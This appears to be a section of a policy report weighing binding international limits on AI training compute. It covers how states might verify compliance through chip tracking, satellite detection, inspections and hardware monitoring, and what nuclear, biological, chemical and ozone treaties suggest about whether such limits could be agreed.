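Binding limits are better than relying on resilience if the worst dangers are ones that no defence could contain and no society could recover from. People who mainly expect cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs should prefer to spend the money and political effort on defences. For those who expect AI to escape human control, the choice depends on whether any defence would still work by then. If none would, the only protection is to stop the system from being built.

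Binding limits are better than a developer's lead if safety research needs more time than the lead allows. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves every year. A developer that spent a six-month lead on safety would reduce it to 7.1%, while a two-year limit would reduce it to 2.5%. If the risk fell by only a tenth each year, the figures would be 9.5% and 8.1%, and the two-year limit would hardly justify a treaty. At that slower rate, a twenty-year limit would reduce the risk to 1.2%, but a generation would go without any benefits superintelligence might have brought.

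The limits must also create less danger than they remove. In the faster case, the two-year limit leaves extinction risk 4.6 percentage points lower than the six-month lead does. If only humanity's survival counts, the limit remains the better choice as long as it adds less than roughly that much danger from war, or from a tyranny as bad as extinction. For people alive today, assuming 1,400-year lives as Bostrom does, the margin is only about one point, because more of them would die during the longer wait.

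## Could compliance be verified?

The United States and China would each want evidence that the other was keeping to a limit on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, splits the task into four checks. Inspectors need to know that data centres report their work accurately, that the reported work is allowed, that the data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody is running a large data centre in secret. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres is little use if others stay hidden. An agreement like MIRI's would also need a check on research.

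### How many chips must inspectors track?

Suppose an AI chip can do 10^15 operations a second and in practice runs at 40% of that speed. In a day it does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

At that rate, 10^24 operations take about 29,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would need to reach three possible limits.

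| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

(MIRI's times, given earlier, are about 2.5 times shorter because they assume that each chip gets through more operations a second.)

These figures are examples of breakout time, which is how long a party needs to gain what the agreement forbids once it starts cheating. Verification is adequate if it detects cheating within that time, preferably early enough for other states to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden site with 1,000 chips. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a training run that exceeds it takes only a month, so inspectors will probably miss the run. If the cap is 10^26, the run takes eight years, so they will almost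 certainly find the site. With 10,000 chips and the same cap, they have about a 61% chance of finding it before the run ends.

The cap also determines how many chips can safely go missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If governments want a breakout time of at least a month and all chips are alike, they can lose track of 100,000 chips (one in 200) under a cap of 10^26, but only 1,000 (one in 20,000) under a cap of 10^24. Both margins would shrink as better training methods forced the caps down.

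The weakness of verification at known data centres, as MIRI admits, is that a country could expel the inspectors and start training. Other states would know at once, but 100,000 chips would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, before any government could organise a response. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they would have about a month to respond.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft treaty proposes tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easiest for new chips. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories make the central component of all advanced AI chips. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that the chips need. Tracking would show a rival how much computing power a country had, but not what models it was building.

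Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Working mainly from public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the margin under a cap of 10^26 and a thousand times the margin under a cap of 10^24. Governments should be able to trace more chips because they have tax and customs records that Epoch AI lacks, but they would have to improve enormously on its results to enforce the lower cap.

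Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Satellite images can help, because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is hiding them, analysts can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips (about 10 megawatts). In the test they rely on, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. A determined government might also be able to hide a larger one, though concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult.

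A detection limit of 10,000 chips is tolerable if the cap is 10^26 FLOP, since any smaller site would need more than nine months to reach it. The same detection limit is useless for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would exceed in three days.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 of these chips, and many factories also draw power steadily. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those data centres, inspectors would have to visit 100 to 300 sites that weren't training AI.

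Inspectors can also count chips in person and install cameras to make sure none leave. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests that governments could begin this immediately because they would need access but no new technology. Chips might eventually report their locations by timing signals to servers around the world. This would reveal only their approximate locations, and engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

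If governments tracked every new chip, finding hidden ones would mostly be a problem in the first years of an agreement, because a secret stockpile could not grow and its chips would age.

### Checking what the chips are doing

In compute accounting, a data centre's operator reports every job, and inspectors check that the jobs add up to everything the chips could have done. The accuracy this requires depends on the size of the training run that inspectors want to rule out. A data centre with 100,000 chips has about 3 million chip-days to use each month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take up nearly all of them, while a run of 10^24 would take about 1%. Inspectors would therefore need measurements accurate to within 1% to rule out an unreported run of the smaller size, but much rougher measurements would be enough for the larger one.

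Inspectors could measure the chips' power use or record the data passing between them. They could also repeat a random sample of the reported work on computers both sides trust and check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues like these methods because technicians could add some of the devices to existing data centres, and both sides could examine them first. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's activity through its network as evidence of what the chips had done. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the work was allowed, and the method does not address undeclared chips.

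The chips could also keep records themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the company designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to falsify them. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including tamper-resistant counters and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to fool it.

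A cruder method, limiting the connections between chips, might be ready sooner. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions exchange very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The data centre could still run existing models, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. Inspectors would check cables, so they would not need to see any code. By the calculation above, one group would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP alone, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Better methods of training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

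If none of these methods were good enough, inspectors could make sure that the chips were switched off and stayed off. This needs hardly any technology, but no one could use the chips.

### Whistleblowers, intelligence and research

Three of the six "layers" of verification in the RAND paper depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. All three are available now and could uncover a project too small to show up on satellite images.

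An AI treaty could reward people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this would work for AI depends on how many people a secret project needed and how loyal they were. It would probably work better in countries where employees can speak to foreigners and journalists without much fear.

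Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers could eventually verify compliance alone, so using several would make cheating much riskier. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. In practice the methods would often fail together, because a sensor attached to a known chip can't reveal an unknown one.

Research is the hardest thing to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier often need far more chips,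 which are easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Besides the auditors and interviews in MIRI's draft, they include search warrants and AI that reads a company's code and reports to inspectors only whether it found a violation. But AI may soon do most AI research, which would make a ban harder to verify because copies of a model are much harder to find than people. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

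The table compares the main tools. The entries on readiness and exposure are judgements based on the technical reviews.

| Tool | What it shows | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Nearly ready for new chips, with large gaps for old ones | The size of a country's AI industry |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | Ready for sites of about 10,000 chips or more | Little that its own satellites don't already show |
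| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Ready, if states allow access | The building's layout, security and possibly its customers |
| Devices attached to chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Needs several years of development | Models and training methods, unless the device hides them |
| Features built into chips | A detailed record of the work | Probably five to eight years away | The same, and perhaps a way to sabotage the chips |
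| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Ready, but with uncertain results | Anything the person knows |
| National intelligence | Anything spies can find | In use already | Anything spies can find |

### Inspections that reveal too much

The last column may decide whether an agreement is possible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep buying weapons when a deal to limit them could leave both sides better off. They argue that states fear both cheating and the inspections that would detect it. Inspectors who could go wherever they liked could confirm that a state was complying, but they would also learn things that could help their own government win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

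In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, this requires

*S* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, and *λ* is the chance that the attempt succeeds before anyone can react. *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with having no deal, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the total saving from the deal, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. The cheater loses this reward if it gets caught or succeeds, since success can't stay secret. With invented values of *S* = 10, *λ* = 20%, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 37.5% to deter cheating.

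Openness also has an upper limit, past which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that limit were a 60% chance of detection, any inspection system with a detection chance between 37.5% and 60% would work. If it were 30%, no deal could satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different settings. One is Iraq, which had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

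Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

The negotiations on medium-range missiles in the 1980s show how states can avoid the trade-off. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

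The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. But three settings are too few to show how often it was decisive, and leaders who dislike a deal can always cite security as their reason. The Iraqi case shows why refusing an inspection is poor proof of guilt. For ambiguous evidence about AI, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, and only later imposing penalties or demanding that a data centre pause.

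The trade-off could be worse for AI than it was for missiles, because an inspector could copy a model's file and leave with the model itself. The best solution so far is a digital version of the missile sensor, which would examine a model or training run and report only whether it complies. Some AI chips already have security features meant to let two parties run a test without seeing each other's data, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot project with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these features.

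Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that a short breakout time need not rule out a deal. With perfect monitoring, a state would notice cheating immediately and could react as fast as if there had been no deal. That argument assumes that keeping the deal does not slow the state's reaction. But a country that had stopped training frontier models and let its researchers leave would be further behind than if it had carried on, so it would need some warning of cheating.

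### Is AI too much like everything else?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspection is more dangerous for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need to see more when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses. What they see also reveals more about a country's other military and industrial activities when its army and industries use the technology widely. The study covers 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

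| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" for arms control |

Nuclear technology can be inspected even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, but inspectors who visit it learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was agreed, satellites had few uses and their purposes were fairly clear. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one, and armies and businesses both relied on space. Three rounds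 of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement covering a technology that is widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and it has serious problems with verification.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". This seems right for a treaty on how armies use AI, because a military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code. It is less convincing for a cap on training compute. The cap would apply to military and civilian systems alike, so inspectors would only have to distinguish a very large training run from other work on the same chips. The study is also a weak basis for a firm prediction about AI, because Vaynman and Volpe deliberately exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, yet describe AI as an enabling technology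 of this kind.

AI's many uses are still a serious obstacle to verification. One data centre might hold a company's best model, hospital records and work for the army, and an inspection could put the secrecy of all three at risk. A government that expects to negotiate could make inspection easier by keeping military work in separate buildings. This separation will become more expensive the longer the government waits.

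Vaynman and Volpe suggest controlling what states do with AI instead of what they possess. One example is the pledge in MIRI's plan about cyberattacks on power grids. To verify it, states would watch for attacks instead of inspecting code. But they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done, so this approach is unsuitable for preventing a superintelligence that nobody could control once it was built.

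### Which commitments could states check?

How reliable verification has to be depends partly on how likely the parties think a catastrophe is. In the earlier worked example, a state that put the risk at 11% needed to be only 50% sure that the other state would show restraint, while a state that put it at 4% needed to expect a penalty of more than 3 for cheating. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 6.

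Governments could already verify some commitments, though the available measures are blunt. They could monitor the production of new AI chips and the construction of data centres that hold tens of thousands of them, if the countries with the chip factories cooperated. They could also check a temporary shutdown of the largest data centres, as Bostrom suggests, because inspectors can see whether machines are running. As Scher and Thiergart point out, greater access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement signed soon would have to be more intrusive or more disruptive than one signed later.

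A cap of around 10^26 FLOP that lets data centres continue other work could become verifiable within several years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think this holds even if developers can train models across many small sites and the rules cover secret military work. Their plan would add monitoring devices to data centres and build one data centre that both sides trust, so it need not wait for a new generation of chips. The Oxford, RAND and MIRI reviews broadly agree that verification is feasible with enough work, but they share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

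A compute cap of 10^24 FLOP may never be fully verifiable. Inspectors could enforce it at known sites, but they would have to account for nearly every chip in the world to be sure nobody was breaking it elsewhere. Full verification would be more realistic if governments tracked new chips for years before the cap took effect, so that few old, untracked chips were left to hide.

Other commitments will probably remain impossible to verify fully. One is MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. A hundred chips could reach that cap in 29 days, and nobody can check what everyone with a copy of a published model does with it. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work. Baker and colleagues add that any fixed limit will probably fail eventually as chips and methods improve, and that governments should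 therefore use the time it gains to prepare defences.

A ban on small-scale research also falls into this group but might still be worth having. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors would leave. That would slow progress considerably but do little to stop a government that had ordered the research.

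## When have states accepted binding limits on other technologies?

States have accepted binding limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, sometimes with few ways to check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two other major arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. So inspections alone can't explain why some limits hold and others fail. Scher and colleagues borrow from existing treaties in their draft, so it matters whether the conditions that made those treaties work also exist for AI.

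### What makes a weapon easier to limit?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts to restrict weapons from the poisoned arrows of ancient India to modern cluster bombs. They attribute success to two factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability here means how much states want a limit, not whether it would make the world better off, so both factors concern what this report earlier called plausibility.

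The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on its military value and its "perceived horribleness". Military value matters most, because states rarely give up a weapon that wins battles or does something no other weapon can. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes a crisis more dangerous or threatens the political order. The crossbow threatened the political order because it let a commoner kill an armoured knight. Popes banned its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. The modern ban on lasers that permanently blind people has been much more successful, partly because armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

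For a binding limit to be feasible, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the practical ability to comply, and a way to see whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. "No gas" is a clear line, whereas rules that allowed bombing or submarine attacks against some targets but not others broke down in wartime.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to limits mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that one agreement makes the next easier. They find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, as states have broken some treaties and kept some informal understandings.

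These criteria are more useful for describing the past than for predicting the future, since a ban's success can make the weapon seem less useful than it was. Most states have given up gas, even though Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of it provides a real advantage by forcing an enemy to fight in masks.

### Nuclear tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed its members to test nuclear weapons only underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. An American test in 1954 covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive fallout, and public alarm grew in many countries.

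In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Underground tests became the main obstacle to an agreement because they can look like earthquakes from far away. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and eventually considered five or six, but the Soviet Union would accept two or three at most. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. This is a clear example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

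The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to agree on a nuclear test ban. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. The difficult negotiations had already lasted more than eight years when the final talks opened in Moscow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

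The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race. France and China continued testing in the atmosphere for years, and the superpowers moved their own tests underground. In 1996, governments concluded a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the US Senate rejected it.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and the recognised nuclear powers to help them do so. In 1958, Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of these weapons. Serious negotiations began in 1965, after China tested a bomb and while the Soviet Union was worried that West Germany might get one. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. States began signing the treaty in July 1968, and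 it took effect in March 1970.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its basic inspections cover only what a state declares. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. About 140 states have since accepted stricter inspections. Before the treaty opened for signature, American officials also warned that a country could legally come close to having a bomb, withdraw, and then build one quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). An AI treaty that left large data centres in place would have the same problem.

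In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic fund, argues in the Asterisk article *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone was initially too weak to explain this. He also credits the superpowers' promises to protect their allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing belief that respectable countries don't build nuclear weapons.

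The NPT restricted other countries far more than it restricted the superpowers. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The treaty is therefore better evidence that two rivals can jointly stop others from catching up than that they can limit their own weapons.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A 1925 protocol had already banned their use in war. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and the main impetus came in 1969, when President Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it was giving up relatively little. States signed the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

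Negotiators could agree on the Biological Weapons Convention more quickly because they left out inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government publicly supported the convention while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

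The convention still has 189 parties and, as Finke notes, none has used its withdrawal clause. It survived such a serious violation partly because the United States didn't need biological weapons to defend itself against a country that had them. An AI limit might not survive a similar violation. If a secret AI project could produce a decisive advantage, other governments would want to find out much sooner than the 17 years it took in this case.

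### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons and requires its members to destroy their stockpiles. States had been trying to control poison gas since 1899, when a declaration at The Hague banned projectiles that spread it. Germany avoided that ban in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. A 1925 protocol then banned the use of gas, but several powers said they would stop observing it if an enemy broke it first, and states could still keep stockpiles.

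Negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on a full ban on chemical weapons in 1980. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians during that decade made a ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable to Moscow. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, nearly 13 years after the working group began, and it took effect in 1997.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Companies helped design the system so that inspectors could work without learning trade secrets. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

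By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. The worst failure has been Syria, which joined in 2013 and used gas again afterwards. Scharre and Lamberth observe that its government was attacking its own people, who could not retaliate in kind. Germany likewise used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it.

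The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent for limits on AI because it shows that inspectors can check a large civilian industry. But inspectors can look for the particular chemicals that a poison gas plant has to handle, and governments wanted far less from chemical weapons than they now want from AI.

### The ozone layer

The ozone treaties are the clearest example of states moving from a loose framework to binding limits. They cover CFCs and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Formal talks began in 1982, but governments doubted the science and could not agree on controls. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was therefore a framework for research and later rules, as the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains.

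Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, states signed the Montreal Protocol. According to EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, the protocol originally required developed countries to cut CFC consumption to 20% below its 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below by 1998. In 1990 members decided to end CFC use in those countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

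Countries report their own production and trade, and scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Every UN member has ratified the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of the century. Downs and colleagues may be right that producers were already willing to make many of the early cuts, but the later ones went much further.

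*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial help for poorer countries. The consensus was less complete in 1987 than this suggests, because some of the strongest evidence arrived after states signed. They first agreed to a moderate cut, with a good way to tighten it.

The protocol's procedure for tightening its rules is probably the most useful part for an AI treaty to copy. Once members agree to speed up cuts in a chemical that the protocol already covers, the change automatically binds every country that has ratified the protocol. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower a compute cap quickly as training methods improved, while requiring fresh consent for something new, such as a ban on research.

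### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed the most ambitious limit in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, an international authority would manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license or inspect the rest. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would eventually give up its bombs.

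Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control of atomic weapons back to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race. The war and the bombing of Hiroshima made leaders willing to discuss plans that would normally have sounded naive. But the order of steps in the US proposal favoured Washington. The Soviet Union would first have had to reveal its uranium resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. The Soviet counterproposal, made five days later, favoured Moscow. It required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

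Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union seems to have wanted a deal on atomic weapons enough to reach one. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, as saying decades later that Stalin would not have given it up. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

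Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, though they warn against reading too much into one case. They suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar explanation for the NPT's success, which is that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else. By this reasoning, an AI cap that preserved one country's lead would be a poor opening offer.

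### Which conditions recur?

The table compares the cases. The judgements are rough, particularly on fear, which is easier to find once an agreement exists.

| Agreement | Time to signature | Shared fear among leaders | Substitute | Few key producers | Workable checks at the start | Agreement of the main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | 8 years, with a final round of 3 weeks | Strong | Underground tests | Yes | Yes, mostly from a distance | Without France and China |
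| NPT, 1968 | 3 years of serious talks | Strong | Alliances, civilian nuclear power | Yes | Partial | Without France and China |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Under 4 years | Moderate | Other weapons | No | No | On paper |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Nearly 13 years | Moderate | Other weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 years after the framework | Growing | Other chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
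| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed within 7 months | Weak | None | Yes | Disputed | No |

Every successful agreement left states with a substitute for what they gave up, and each had the support of the powers that mattered most to it. States usually shared some fear as well, though its strength varied. Having few producers helped but wasn't essential. States also signed the biological weapons ban without workable checks on compliance, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat. Crises sped up several agreements, but Nixon gave up US biological weapons without a crisis.

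These cases can't show how likely an agreement is when the conditions are present. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception, since states usually compete without any limits. Historians don't write about treaties that no one proposed. Suppose leaders shared a strong fear in all five successful cases, but also in 20 others where no agreement followed. Fear would then have led to an agreement only one time in five, but someone who studied only the successes would think it always did.

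### Does AI meet the same conditions?

**Shared fear.** No AI incident has yet been as frightening as Hiroshima or the Cuban missile crisis. Governments acted on ozone depletion before most of the harm arrived, but they had measurements of the ozone hole. There is no comparable measurement of how close AI is to escaping control.

Companies that switched from CFCs to another refrigerant lost little, and no country could have dominated its rivals by keeping CFCs. If governments capped new AI models, existing ones would be a good substitute for most businesses, but not for a government that expected a new system to give it military dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful.

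A substitute can also defeat the purpose of a limit. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, so weapons development continued. Better training methods could similarly undermine a compute cap by letting developers build more capable models without exceeding it.

Of the conditions that have helped states accept binding limits, AI best fits that of having few producers, because so few companies can make advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) counters that smugglers have already taken many such chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that technical knowledge, unlike uranium, can be copied without limit. These are good reasons to expect the advantage to shrink, but they don't show that it has gone, since the largest training runs still need tens of thousands of chips. Scharre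 and Lamberth warn that export controls can make a technology easier to limit at first but also push the excluded country to build its own industry.

Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, which outsiders could see, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads was harder. Military software is also hard to check, since its owner can replace it the same day an inspector approves it. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, such as computing hardware.

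A compute cap has the advantage of being a clear number. But Scharre and Lamberth also find that early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details that may change, as the loophole for gas canisters showed. A cap on FLOP depends on such a detail, so it would need something like Montreal's adjustment rule to remain useful.

AI has the advantage that few main powers would need to agree, because the United States and China could cover most of the relevant computing between them. But limits on nuclear weapons also depended on just two powers in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union, and they still didn't agree.

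### How far can these cases guide AI policy?

On the hopeful reading, states can accept strict limits within a few years once their interests align. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the superpowers' missile talks as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. The NPT took three years of serious negotiation, and the last round of test ban talks took three weeks. Robichaud adds that weak rules can be strengthened, as nuclear rules were after India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

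The short negotiations followed long preparation. Before the 1963 test ban, scientists and diplomats had spent years working out which nuclear tests they could detect, and the Montreal Protocol built on talks that began in 1982. The nuclear rules took about three decades to mature. AI may advance too fast for such a long process, as the earlier example of a three-year negotiation suggests, so there is a good case for starting the technical work and the framework now.

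Even when states successfully negotiate binding limits, those limits may not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation.

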